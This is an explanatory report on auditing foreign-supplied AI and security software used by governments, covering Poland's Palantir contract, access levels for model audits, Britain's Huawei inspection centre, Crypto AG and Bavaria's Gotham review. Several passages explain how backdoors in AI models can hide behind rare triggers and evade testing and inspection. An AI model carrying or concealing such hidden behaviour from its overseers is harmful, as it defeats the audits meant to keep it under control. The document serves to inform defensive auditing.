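# Can governments audit foreign-supplied AI models used in their security functions?

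## What inspecting an AI model involves

Police forces, armed forces and intelligence services in many countries use AI models and analysis software made by foreign companies. Auditing such a system means examining it closely enough to judge whether it does what the supplier promises and whether it does anything else. Laws, contracts or official secrecy may prevent a government from inspecting it. Even with full permission, a government may not learn what it needs, because an AI model's workings are much harder to understand than an ordinary program's.

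On 27 November 2026, Poland's defence ministry signed a five-year agreement, worth roughly $300 million, with the Polish arm of Palantir, an American company that makes data-analysis software for armies, police forces and spy agencies (Warsaw Business Journal, *Experts criticize Poland’s deal with Palantir*, 2026). The ministry is buying the Maven Smart System, which the Polish army will call Saturn. The system merges data from drones, satellites and radars into one picture of the battlefield and uses AI to detect objects, classify them and help pick targets (Rzeczpospolita, *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował*, 2026).

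Before Poland's defence ministry bought Palantir's system, the special services checked it, the General Staff and the cyber command compared it with the army's needs, and the state's legal office approved the contract. The army's analysis took three years, according to Świerczyński's *Czar czy czort?* (2026). Geekweek's *Polska armia kupiła od USA kontrowersyjny system sztucznej inteligencji* reports the ministry's assurances that the army alone owns the encryption keys, the servers and the data, and that Palantir gets no remote access and cannot on its own alter the software in ways that break these terms. Protesters in Warsaw, joined by members of parliament from three groups, had called for an independent, public audit of the risks before the contract was signed, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tajna umowa MON z amerykańskim gigantem AI?* (2026). The public got a list of the bodies that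 did the checking, but no error rates or account of the tests.

An officer about to rely on Saturn would want to know whether it works on Polish cases, such as telling a Russian T-72 tank from a PT-91, which Poland developed from the same Soviet design, in a snowy forest and through the cameras on Polish drones. The officer would also want to know whether it treats groups of people unequally. In targeting, it might mistake farmers in one region for fighters; in police face recognition, it might produce more false matches for women or for people with darker skin. The officer would also want to know whether the system has a backdoor, which is built-in behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. For example, a detector might ignore any vehicle with a certain pattern painted on its roof. Finally, the officer would ask whether the system can leak data to its maker, and whether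 the maker or its government can switch it off. Nearly all of the ministry's public assurances concern leaks and shutdown.

### What there is to inspect

A company makes an AI model by running a very large collection of examples, called training data, through a program that adjusts a set of numbers until the program's outputs fit the examples. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves. The training data is labelled pictures for an image detector and mostly text for a language model. The maker of a proprietary model keeps its weights and training data secret. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not its training data.

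System instructions and updates also matter to an inspector. System instructions are text that the supplier or the buyer places ahead of every user's request, telling a language model, for example, what tone to take or which subjects to refuse. Two installations with identical weights can behave quite differently under different instructions. Updates can replace any part of the system, including the weights. *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in September 2026, cites Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, which retires each model after a short life and requires customers to move to the next. It argues that Australia could negotiate perfect access today and find within six months that the capability had moved to a successor. An inspection therefore covers only the version inspected. This weakens the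 Polish assurance about software changes. As reported, the assurance rules out changes that would break the terms on data and access, which a routine update with a newly trained detector might not do.

Reading source code, the text that programmers write, works tolerably well for inspecting ordinary software, so reading a model's weights might seem the obvious remedy. For example, if a program contains the rule "flag any object longer than 6 metres that moves faster than 20 kilometres an hour", a reviewer can find the rule, work out how it treats every possible object, and challenge it.

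A very small learned model might do a similar job with three weights. It computes

score = 0.5 × length + 0.1 × speed − 5

and flags the object if the score is above zero. A 7-metre vehicle at 30 kilometres an hour scores 1.5, so the model flags it. The same vehicle, parked, scores −1.5 and passes. With three numbers a person can still see what is going on, including the awkward fact that a parked tank of that length gets through.

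Working models chain such sums together. Each unit in the network takes its inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and computes

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the w's and b are weights. It passes the result to units in the next layer, which do the same, through dozens of layers with thousands of units in each. (Language models add other operations, but these sums do much of the work.) After the first layer the x's no longer stand for length or speed. They are mixtures, then mixtures of mixtures, and none of them has a name. The max(0, …) step silences a unit whenever its sum falls below zero, so one weight may matter a great deal for some inputs and not at all for others. Nobody can look at a single weight in the thirtieth layer and say what it is for, and that includes the engineers who trained the model.

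A language model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. That size makes the weights harder to inspect, but a much smaller model would pose the same problem. The program that runs the weights is ordinary code, sometimes under a thousand lines. A reviewer who reads all of it can see how the numbers get multiplied, but not what the model has learned about, for example, tanks.

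A backdoor in source code occupies a line or a few lines, so a careful reader may find it, although clever programmers can disguise it. In an AI model, training can spread a backdoor as slight changes across a great many weights, leaving no line to find. Inspectors can instead run experiments on the weights.

### Kinds of access

An inspector with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. An inspector with white-box access can also read the weights and run experiments on them. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), this lets the inspector watch the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. The inspector can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail.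 White-box access also allows the inspector to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, and see how its outputs change.

A third kind, which the same paper calls outside-the-box access, covers documents and development records: the training method, data, code, deployment details, and the supplier's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access and evidence in AI auditing, defines white-box access more broadly, to include the training procedure and source code but typically not the training data. The narrower definition is more useful to a government buyer because a supplier can hand over the model's weights and withhold its records, or hand over the records and withhold the weights.

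The table shows how far each kind of access goes towards the officer's four questions.

| | Does it work on our cases? | Does it treat groups unequally? | Does it hide behaviour? | Can it leak data or be switched off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Yes, for the kinds of case tried | Yes, given enough test cases for each group | Only if a test happens to hit the trigger | Only leaks that show in the answers |
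| White-box access | Yes, and the inspector can search for failures | Yes, with some chance of finding out why | In part | Hardly: that depends on the installation |
| Documents and development records | Indirectly | In part: they can show who is missing from the training data | In part: they can show who could have tampered | In large part, together with a look at the machines and network |

Testing from outside is more useful than it sounds for the first two columns. The discussion of access and evidence treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and auditors can easily query an AI system repeatedly. A statistical rule of thumb is that if n independent tests produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A thousand Polish drone images without a mistake would put the error rate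 under roughly 0.3%, as long as the images resemble what the drones will see in use. The same arithmetic shows why tests for unequal treatment need care: if only 30 of those images show people from some minority, a perfect result on them is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

Random testing is unlikely to expose a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one input out of a billion, ten million random tests would have about a 1% chance of including it, and whoever plants the backdoor can choose something much rarer. Black-box results show how the system behaves on the inputs and version tested. The same discussion also claims that they are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but a backdoor can make it behave differently in use than in testing.

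White-box access makes an audit more likely to find problems but does not guarantee that it will, and experiments are needed to measure how much it helps. Development records can show who handled the training data and the weights, but they are reliable only if the supplier is honest and keeps good records.

The risks of data leaking or the model being shut down depend mostly on things outside the model. A file of weights cannot send data by itself, but the software around it can, and so can a model that its operators have connected to tools for sending messages or running commands. An inspector therefore has to examine network connections, licence checks and the update channel. Much of this changes with on-premise deployment, where the supplier's model runs on machines in the buyer's own buildings. One kind of leak does involve the weights themselves. The Lowy Institute imagines an Australian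 defence model that has learned from years of intelligence marked for Australian eyes only. The files stay secure, but the model is now better at spotting an adversary's submarines, and the marking on the files does not determine who controls that skill.

Bucknall, Chan and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose their access and methods, since otherwise nobody can interpret the result. The news that Polish services vetted Maven is hard to assess for this reason. The services may have spent months working with the model weights, or they may have reviewed security paperwork and watched demonstrations.

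### Models and conventional software

Much of the public record on foreign systems used by police and militaries concerns older kinds of software, such as Gotham, Palantir's product for police and intelligence agencies. DW's *German police expands use of Palantir surveillance software* (2025) describes an officer typing in a name and getting back an address, fines, a criminal record and material from phones and social media. Gotham mostly joins databases that used to be separate and searches them quickly. Critics in the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, call the software deliberately opaque. Programmers wrote its rules, so if Palantir gave a reviewer access to the source code, the reviewer could read it and trace a search result back to the records that produced it. A large AI model, by contrast, stays opaque even after its maker has handed everything over.

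Inspection of conventional software can produce clear findings. *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army* (Reuters, October 2025) reported on an internal US Army memo about a battlefield communications network being built by the weapons company Anduril, Palantir and others. The memo described "fundamental security" problems and rated the network a "very high risk". The Army had ample leverage as a customer in the suppliers' own country, and security reviewers were looking for the kind of fault they know how to find.

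Products increasingly combine conventional software with trained models. Saturn's fusion of radar and drone feeds is mostly conventional engineering, while its object detection relies on trained models, so a successful review of the fusion software reveals little about the object detection. The label "AI" in a contract or headline does not show which kind of inspection is possible. When officials say a system has passed review, it is worth asking which part the reviewers examined.

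### Who supplies whom

Allied governments buy heavily from American companies. Besides the Polish contract, police in three of Germany's sixteen states were using Palantir software by August 2025, including Hesse since 2017 and Bavaria since 2024. *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that European defence ministries were looking for ways to rely less on American technology. Some officials conceded in The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives* that Europe has no exact equivalent with Palantir's scale and operational experience. Świerczyński thinks the Polish army, which has tried to build its own system, could not catch up within a few years. A buyer without an alternative supplier has little leverage to insist on seeing a model's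 weights.

South Wales Police began using live face recognition from the Japanese company NEC in 2017. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 language model, and any ministry in the world could download them. A ministry that does so has full white-box access without negotiating a contract, but nobody is obliged to answer its questions about the training data.

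An AI model is harder to classify as foreign once a government has adapted it. The Lowy Institute describes a plausible Australian defence application that combines an American base model, further training on Australian classified data, servers in Australia, updates from Anthropic, and successor models subject primarily to US law. An inspector might have full access to the servers and the Australian data but no access to the base model.

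India may go further and avoid the problem. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (9 November 2026) quotes officials who expect the government to favour Indian models in state-run sectors such as defence and aerospace. Critical central and state departments might have to avoid foreign companies' most advanced models completely. The defence sector is already developing air-gapped language models, which are cut off from the internet and all outside networks. The government has approved 20 models from 12 start-ups under a programme worth about 104 billion rupees. One official said the best domestic models have up to 80% of the capacity of the leading ones, but did not say how this was measured.

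A home supplier addresses some of the officer's worries. Indian courts and inspectors have authority over an Indian company, and no foreign government can order it to cut off the army. But the supplier's nationality does not affect whether a model recognises the right tank or misjudges one group more than another, so an Indian ministry would have to run the same tests on an Indian model as on an American one.

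A government also has to know where its models are. A freedom of information request showed that Britain's defence ministry does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces, Thomas reported in November (*UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, 2026).

There is little evidence from intelligence services because their purchases and reviews are secret. In one of the few public cases, France's domestic intelligence agency renewed its contract with Palantir in 2025, then decided against using the company's AI tools, according to the Russian trade outlet CNews in *Французская разведка отказывается от ИИ Palantir ради сохранения суверенитета* (2026). The headline gives the motive as preserving sovereignty. It is not public whether French analysts also examined the tools and disliked what they found, and a service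 that found a real flaw in a supplier's model would have good reasons to keep it secret.

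## Records of telecom and cipher equipment reviews

Britain made an exception to this secrecy for one supplier. From 2010, specialists with high security clearances examined the source code of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone-network equipment, and between 2015 and 2021 the government published yearly accounts of their work. Inspectors of a foreign AI model will probably have a harder task, because Huawei's phone masts and exchanges ran conventional software, the company cooperated, and the inspectors had a decade to gain experience.

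### The Huawei centre in Banbury

According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *HCSEC Report*, Huawei and the British government agreed in 2010 on how to provide reasonable assurance that the company's growing part in the country's networks posed no threat to national security. Under this agreement, Huawei set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei's British subsidiary owned the centre and agreed its budget each year. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, directed the technical work and decided which products mattered for national security.

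All permanent staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the British intelligence services must hold. Vetting typically took six months, and recruits worked under escort until it was complete. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*, three people who had already started work failed vetting in 2017 and had to leave. Few candidates had both the technical skill and a background that would pass vetting.

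The Oversight Board dates from 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members included more Huawei managers, officials from several ministries, and security chiefs from the phone companies BT and Vodafone. GCHQ had the final say in any disagreement. In practice the members, including Huawei's executives, agreed unanimously on each report from 2018 to 2021 and put nothing in a secret annex, even though some findings were very critical of the company.

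Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre. They judged the safeguards effective every time but found some lapses. In 2019 Huawei received three of the centre's reports, all about minor problems, before the NCSC or the phone companies did. In 2020 the company delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late. The board complained that, for part of that year, a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

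The inspectors also spent years reading incomplete code. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending Banbury only the source code for features that British phone companies had bought. The centre ran into the problem in 2011, when it first tried to rebuild a product from the code it held and failed. In December 2016 Huawei promised the full code, which it finished sending in 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. By then the centre had been running for seven years, with security-cleared staff and a cooperative supplier.

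### What the inspectors found

In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. A year later the board could give "only limited assurance", a phrase it repeated in its next two reports. The table lists the figures by the year the work was done, and the board published them the following year.

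| Year of work | Staff at year's end | Products examined | Flaws reported | Binary equivalence shown | Board's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | No figure published | 27 | "A significant number" | 1 product | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 38 | 39 | Several hundred | No further product | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 | Significantly more than in 2018 | 8 product builds | Limited assurance |
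| 2020 | 39 | 24 | No figure published | 8 product builds | No overall improvement in quality |

The centre also examined three to five whole network set-ups a year. The number of products it examined fell to 24 in 2020 because of the pandemic, since staff could do the core work only inside the secure building.

Many of the flaws were serious and rather basic, including default passwords, weak cryptography, and errors that would let an outsider crash equipment or overrun its memory by sending it malformed data. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes a 4G base station that contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, plus 304 partial copies. Anyone fixing a fault in OpenSSL would have had to find and fix every copy. Huawei's next version of the station's software had only six complete copies but still appeared to contain code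 with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

The source code for the same base station could also mislead a reviewer. Programmers use standard functions to copy data from one part of memory to another, and Huawei's own rules required the safe kind, which check that the data will fit. The inspectors found that about 11% of the direct calls to copying functions on one public-facing circuit board used the unsafe kind. They also found lines in the source that gave an unsafe function a safe-sounding name, so a reviewer skimming the code would see the word "SAFE" while the machine ran the unsafe version. The oversight board thought that developers might be actively hiding bad practice.

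The NCSC said in both 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference. It attributed them to poor engineering. This is only partly reassuring, because a deliberate weakness can look exactly like a mistake, and an attacker from any country could have exploited the mistakes.

In the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, the NCSC attributed the rising count of flaws to the centre's better tools and a few very badly written components, rather than to a decline in Huawei's products. Nobody knows how many flaws the centre missed, but the NCSC thought it highly likely that unexamined products would have new flaws.

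In 2019 the centre also found a flaw of national significance. Since 2012 it had reported its findings to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time, but in rare cases it could delay giving Huawei the full details so that the British side had time to protect itself. It did so that year. The board did not publish what the flaw was. It separately described critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-line equipment that forced phone companies to take "extraordinary action". Huawei fixed those, but its fix added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited these flaws in Britain.

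The delay made sense only because Britain could act without Huawei's help. The phone companies ran their own networks and could limit who could send traffic to the vulnerable equipment. In an emergency, the NCSC could also direct how Huawei repaired equipment already in use, and it did so in one case in 2019.

"Limited assurance" referred only to whether the arrangement could keep long-term risks under control, a narrower meaning than the headlines suggested. The board stressed that it was not describing how secure British networks were at the time. It said it could give even limited assurance only because the centre understood the existing defects fairly well. That knowledge was hard to apply to new products because Huawei's teams worked in different ways. In 2019 four phone companies were using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each version.

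By the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei had repaired the faults that the centre had reported in 2020. It had also made good progress with an old operating system whose maker was ending normal support. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced about half of the circuit boards that used it, another 23% had reached the end of their supported life, and a quarter still had to be dealt with. Inspection had led Huawei to fix individual faults without changing the way it produced them, and the oversight board saw no overall improvement in the quality of its software.

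### Binary equivalence

A program called a compiler translates source code into a binary, the bytes that a processor executes. An inspector who has read the source code therefore still has to show that the binary in the phone mast came from it, which is known as proving binary equivalence.

Take a router that lets an engineer in when he types the maintenance code 4711. In the source this is one readable line: if the code equals 4711, open a session. On an Intel-type processor the comparison can come out as five bytes, 3D 67 12 00 00. The 3D means "compare with the number that follows", and the rest is 4711 in the form the chip reads. To check the router, the inspectors go through these steps:

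1. The supplier hands over the source code and everything used to build the product, including the compiler, its settings and the scripts that run it.
2. The inspectors read the source.
3. They build the binary themselves, on their own machines.
4. They compare it, byte by byte, with the binary that customers actually install.
5. They account for every difference.

Some differences are harmless, such as the build date, which many compilers write into the file. But suppose the installed binary also contains the bytes 3D 0F 27 00 00, which encode a comparison with 9999, a number that appears nowhere in the source. Somebody has added a second way in, and reading the source would not have revealed it.

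The comparison works only if the same source produces the same bytes each time, apart from a few differences that the inspectors can explain. Huawei's builds did not meet this condition. The centre found that the company's build machines still held leftovers from earlier jobs, that some of its compilers were out of support and could give different results from the same input, and that components with identical version numbers differed in substance. It could not recreate many of the build environments. With thousands of unexplained differences between two untampered builds, inspectors could easily miss an extra five bytes.

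GCHQ's security arm first demanded proper record-keeping for builds in 2010. The centre reported many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei rejected the report. In 2017 the two sides worked together on four products and got one, a piece of broadband equipment, to build repeatably. No British phone company could use that version, because it depended on software that their networks did not have. By the end of 2018 the centre and the NCSC had agreed that Huawei would do better to rebuild its whole process from scratch.

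Huawei improved after that. The centre verified eight product builds in 2019, and Huawei supplied eight that met the standard in 2020. The board did not say whether they were the same eight, so the published total is between nine and seventeen if the first broadband product is counted separately. Huawei promised binary equivalence for all network products sold in Britain from December 2020, but no public report shows whether it kept the promise.

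The NCSC also warned that a match proves nothing about quality. A binary can correspond perfectly to source code that is full of holes.

For an AI model, checking that two files of weights are identical takes seconds, although proving that a particular machine is running those weights is harder. Checking that the weights came from the training data and code the supplier has shown is much harder, because it would mean repeating the training. For a large model, that costs millions of dollars and would rarely produce exactly the same weights twice.

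### Huawei's reply

In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019), Huawei said it took the concerns very seriously. It argued, as the NCSC did, that the discovery of problems showed the centre was working properly, and it pointed to the finding about Chinese state interference. Its directors had approved an initial $2 billion for a company-wide programme to improve its software engineering. Huawei also said its products had served three billion people in more than 170 countries and were more stable and reliable than the industry average.

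The last point is not evidence of security, since a system can run for years without a fault and still be easy to break into. The board welcomed the money but called it a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified. It recalled that Huawei had made similar commitments in 2012 and that no discernible improvement had followed. In 2019 the centre found significant flaws in a product that had already been through the new programme.

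### Why Britain ordered Huawei out

The inspectors' findings alone did not end Huawei's role. In January 2020, after two reports of "limited assurance", the government decided that phone companies could keep using high-risk suppliers in parts of their 5G networks. One condition for Huawei was that the centre continue its work.

In May 2020 the United States tightened its export rules, requiring foreign chip makers to get a licence to supply Huawei with chips made using American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips, and the NCSC concluded that it had to change its strategy for managing the company. According to the Oversight Board's later summary, the NCSC was concerned that it and the centre might no longer be able to provide sufficient assurance for some products. On 14 July 2020 the UK government told phone companies to stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment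 after the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The Oversight Board had no input into the decision.

The sanctions triggered the ban, but they mattered so much partly because of what the inspectors had learned. The centre, with about 40 staff, was meeting its targets, but the many versions of Huawei's products already added to its work. It had warned that products with substitute parts would take more effort to assess, especially for hardware, and that this could limit how many products Britain could use. A supplier with tidier engineering might have avoided a ban despite the change of chips. The US government had also pressed Britain for more than a year to exclude Huawei, and in March 2020 a group of Conservative members of parliament had rebelled over the issue. Because of this political pressure, it is hard to know how much the technical argument would have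 achieved alone.

The government gave broader reasons when it made the ban legally binding in October 2022. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport argued in its *Final Huawei Designation Notice* (2022) that depending on Huawei increased the possible harm from a systemic failure or a hostile attack, and that Huawei's combined risks significantly exceeded those of other suppliers. According to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022), 35 network operators received the order.

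### The centre since 2021

The 2021 report appears to be the last one published. In mid-2023, City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* relayed a Telegraph story that Nadine Dorries had decided to shelve the next one while she was culture secretary. Work in Banbury continued, but it was unclear whether anyone was still writing annual reports.

The law still requires someone to inspect Huawei's remaining equipment. The UK government's *Huawei Draft Designated Vendor Direction v2* would have barred operators from using such equipment unless they had first provided it to the Banbury centre. The UK government's *Final Huawei Designated Vendor Direction* requires an evaluation under "the relevant Risk Mitigation Strategy", without naming the centre at that point. Cyber Security Evaluations Limited has owned the centre since November 2020. Huawei and the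 NCSC moved the centre into this company because the US had put Huawei's British subsidiary on a trade blacklist, which was delaying deliveries of the inspectors' tools. Companies House's *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* lists the company as active at a Banbury address, and CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* reports that it filed accounts for 2024 and a routine statement in December 2025. These filings are weak evidence that the inspections continue, because a company can file accounts without inspecting anything.

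British policy has meanwhile shifted towards excluding risky suppliers. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reported in September that late amendments to a cyber security bill would let ministers restrict such suppliers across critical infrastructure. With such a power, a government can exclude a supplier without inspecting its products, but it has to judge the supplier on other grounds, such as ownership and the laws of its home country.

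### Code-viewing centres and compulsory tests

Other arrangements have given governments less. Huawei opened a security laboratory in Bonn in November 2018 and a "transparency centre" in Brussels in March 2019, where customers and officials could examine code and test products. Visitors came to the company's premises for limited periods. Neither site had permanent vetted inspectors working to a state agency's programme, or an annual public report. Germany did not rely on them. In 2024 its government agreed with the phone companies that they would remove Huawei parts from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026.

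Microsoft has let governments inspect the source code of Windows and other products since 2003, and it later opened viewing centres in several regions, including one in Beijing. This helps governments understand how a feature works or check a specific concern. But Windows has tens of millions of lines of code and changes every month, so a visiting team can read only a small part of one version. Russia has demanded its own reviews of Western companies' software.

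Kaspersky, the Russian maker of antivirus software, opened its first transparency centre in Zurich in 2018, after the US government had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Visitors could inspect its source code, updates and virus-detection rules. They could also rebuild the software and compare it with the released version, a form of binary equivalence. This was more than most suppliers offer, but it did not remove concerns about the software, because antivirus software has deep access to a computer and constantly receives updates from its maker. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's information-security agency advised users to replace Kaspersky's products. It reasoned that the Russian government could force the company to act against its will, and that outsiders could not check the software's permanent encrypted connection to the company's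 servers. The United States banned sales in 2024. Neither government needed to find a backdoor in the code, because both were worried about what the next update might contain.

Since April 2025, India has required makers of internet-connected surveillance cameras to submit hardware, software and source code to approved laboratories before selling in the country. The rule applies to every maker, but officials were mainly concerned about Chinese cameras. The tests check for known weaknesses, such as an open debugging port or unencrypted traffic. Making the tests a legal condition of sale gives India far more leverage than a visitor to a vendor's showroom has. The difficulty is laboratory capacity. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the laboratories had finished only a few dozen of several hundred applications, and manufacturers warned of shortages. Testing camera models before sale also does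 not establish what the factory ships afterwards.

### Crypto AG

All of these schemes assume that the supplier might be hiding something from the inspectors. The Swiss company Crypto AG hid its real owners from nearly everyone. It sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, many of which trusted it because Switzerland was neutral. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the firm in 1970. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

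The machines scrambled a message by combining it with a long stream of characters that looked random. American codebreakers helped design some of the machines so that the stream repeated much sooner than it should have. This flaw resembled a backdoor in an AI model because a customer who ran ordinary statistical tests would see nothing wrong, while anyone who knew about the repetition could recover the messages.

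According to the Post, Argentina concluded after the Falklands war of 1982 that its Crypto AG equipment had compromised its communications. The company sent an expert to Buenos Aires, who blamed an outdated speech scrambler and insisted that the main product was unbreakable, and the Argentines kept buying. Mengia Caflisch, an engineer at the firm, and her colleagues broke one of its ciphers using about 100 characters of known text. So skilled people who had the designs could find the weakness. But even a customer with such people could not assume that its findings about one machine held for others, since the firm sold secure versions to some countries and rigged ones to others.

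Swiss officials did not protect foreign customers either. In the mid-1990s, after Iran had jailed one of the company's salesmen, the federal police investigated the rumours of manipulation and found no proof. In November 2020, the parliamentary delegation that supervises Switzerland's intelligence services found that the foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company, and had later used this knowledge for its own spying. Ministers learned of it only in 2019. The delegation held that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the company's activities. If a customer had asked Swiss officials for an audit, it would have come from a state that was benefiting from the weakness.

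### Conditions for a useful review

The British, German, Indian and Swiss cases suggest that a review of foreign technology is worth little unless the following conditions hold.

1. The inspectors receive the complete product and everything used to make it. Banbury spent years on extracts that Huawei had chosen.
2. They can show that the thing they examined is the thing in use, on each machine or at least on machines they pick themselves.
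3. The buyer decides what to examine and when. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2018, the NCSC picked a component itself and had Huawei's engineers search the live development database for it, which exposed a mess that the company's presentation had not.
4. The inspectors answer to the buyer, even if the supplier pays them, and nobody with an interest in the flaw stands between them and the buyer.
5. There are enough skilled people and good tools to keep pace with new versions. Almost 40 cleared specialists managed about 40 products in a good year.
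6. A method exists that would reveal the fault if it were there. Caflisch could break a weak cipher because mathematicians knew how to attack ciphers.
7. The buyer can act on bad news by limiting the damage itself, forcing a repair or switching supplier.
8. Other governments cannot easily disrupt the arrangement. American sanctions delayed the British inspectors' tools and changed the products they were inspecting.
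9. Somebody checks the inspectors and publishes enough for outsiders to judge the result.

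## Records of reviews of foreign police and military software

Buyers of police and military software rarely get anything like the access to code that Huawei gave Britain. Bavaria, whose police use Palantir's Gotham under the name VeRA to research and analyse data across databases, came closest. A German research institute examined Gotham's source code before the police loaded real data into it. Bavarian officials believe nobody had done this before, according to the interior ministry of neighbouring Baden-Württemberg in its reply to a member of its parliament, Goll (2025), in *Palantir Gotham*.

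### The Bavarian contract

Bavaria's State Criminal Police Office chose Palantir in March 2022 after a Europe-wide tender, for a five-year contract at about €5 million a year. In the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Herrmann* (2022), interior minister Joachim Herrmann promised that an independent German institute would first check the whole program and its source code. The police would withdraw from the contract unless the institute confirmed "100 percent" compliance with high security standards. No review of a large program can meet that standard, because reviewers who find no backdoor may still have missed one.

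In *Offene Fragen nach dem Zuschlag für neues Recherche- und Analysesystem*, Adjei and Schulze (2022), two Green members of the Bavarian parliament, asked the interior ministry 24 questions about the police's contract with Palantir. The ministry's answers of 13 May 2022 describe the terms in unusual detail. The contract lets the police have the source code reviewed at regular intervals. Palantir does the maintenance, at least at first, but only on police premises and with qualified police staff present. The ministry ruled out remote maintenance. Palantir's employees must pass security vetting and register before each visit, and they can access only the parts of the system they need. The police run the software inside their own network, without an internet connection, and keep its components separate from their other systems.

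These terms mostly protect against leaks. A hidden function that copies files is of little use to a spy if the machine has no outside connection. A visiting engineer could still carry data out on a memory stick. The escort is there to prevent that, but can do so only if they understand what the engineer is doing.

### The no-spy clause

The contract also has a "no-spy" clause, which concerns what the software does, not whether the supplier helps foreign intelligence services, as the name suggests. Bavaria took it from the federal government's standard contract for IT purchases. Baden-Württemberg, which bought Gotham through Bavaria's framework contract, described its own security terms in reply to Binder (2025), in *Verwendung der Palantir-Software in der Landesverwaltung Baden-Württemberg*. Those terms prohibit the software and its updates from containing functions for unwanted transfers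 of data in or out, unwanted changes to data, or unwanted extensions such as backdoors.

The federal template defines an activity as "unwanted" if the customer did not ask for it in the specification, the supplier did not describe it concretely in the offer, and the customer has not expressly authorised it. This works quite well for ordinary software, because a supplier can list what its program does, but it would work badly for a trained model. No supplier can describe in advance how a model will respond to every possible input, so the two sides might never agree on whether a strange result was an unwanted function or just an error.

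If Palantir breaches the clause, Bavaria can end the contract immediately and, where the facts justify it, start criminal proceedings. The ministry did not mention a fine or compensation. When Adjei and Schulze asked how it would check compliance, it pointed to the sealed-off, monitored servers and the source code review, so enforcing the clause depends on those two checks. Ending the contract would also leave the police without their system. In the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Herrmann* (2025), the minister said there was no competitive alternative on the European market, and a buyer who believes that will hesitate to terminate over a doubtful case.

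### Two questions the ministry left partly open

Adjei and Schulze asked how the police would ensure that the reviewed source code exactly matched the installed program. Huawei's inspectors in Banbury spent years trying to establish this match, which is called binary equivalence. The ministry replied that whoever won the review contract would investigate serious security concerns. The reviewers would read the source code and look into how far they could test the installed software in a laboratory. A continuing review would also cover the installation.

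All of this could be useful, but the ministry did not commit to building the program from the reviewed source code and comparing the result with the copy on the police servers. A laboratory test is a weak substitute for this comparison because it would probably miss a function triggered only by a particular name in a police report.

The two members also asked whether an institute would review the full source code after every update. The ministry answered that the contract allowed regular reviews and that further work would depend on the results of the first. So an update can go into use without a full review.

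The effort involved probably explains some of this. The police commissioned the first review in June 2022 and the institute had finished it by mid-February 2023, so it took up to eight months. If a supplier released a new version every month, reviewing each one this way could mean eight reviews running at once. Reading only the changed lines would be much quicker, but the supplier would have to hand over the source code of every version, and the buyer would have to keep reviewers who remember the earlier ones.

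### What the Fraunhofer institute examined

The Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology (SIT) carried out the review. Its report is secret, and the fullest public description is second-hand, from Baden-Württemberg's reply to Goll. Palantir gave the institute the complete source code of the version then current and access to a development environment, the tools and settings programmers use to work on the software. The reviewers read code by hand and ran scanners that automatically search source code for known kinds of weakness. They also did penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system as an attacker would, and considered how to handle updates. They found no function that would allow data to leave improperly or allow unauthorised access.

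This review was better in several respects than most governments get. The institute worked for the police, not Palantir, and had the whole source code, whereas the Banbury inspectors worked for years from extracts. The development environment might have allowed the institute to rebuild the program and compare the result with the supplied version, but the public accounts do not mention such a check.

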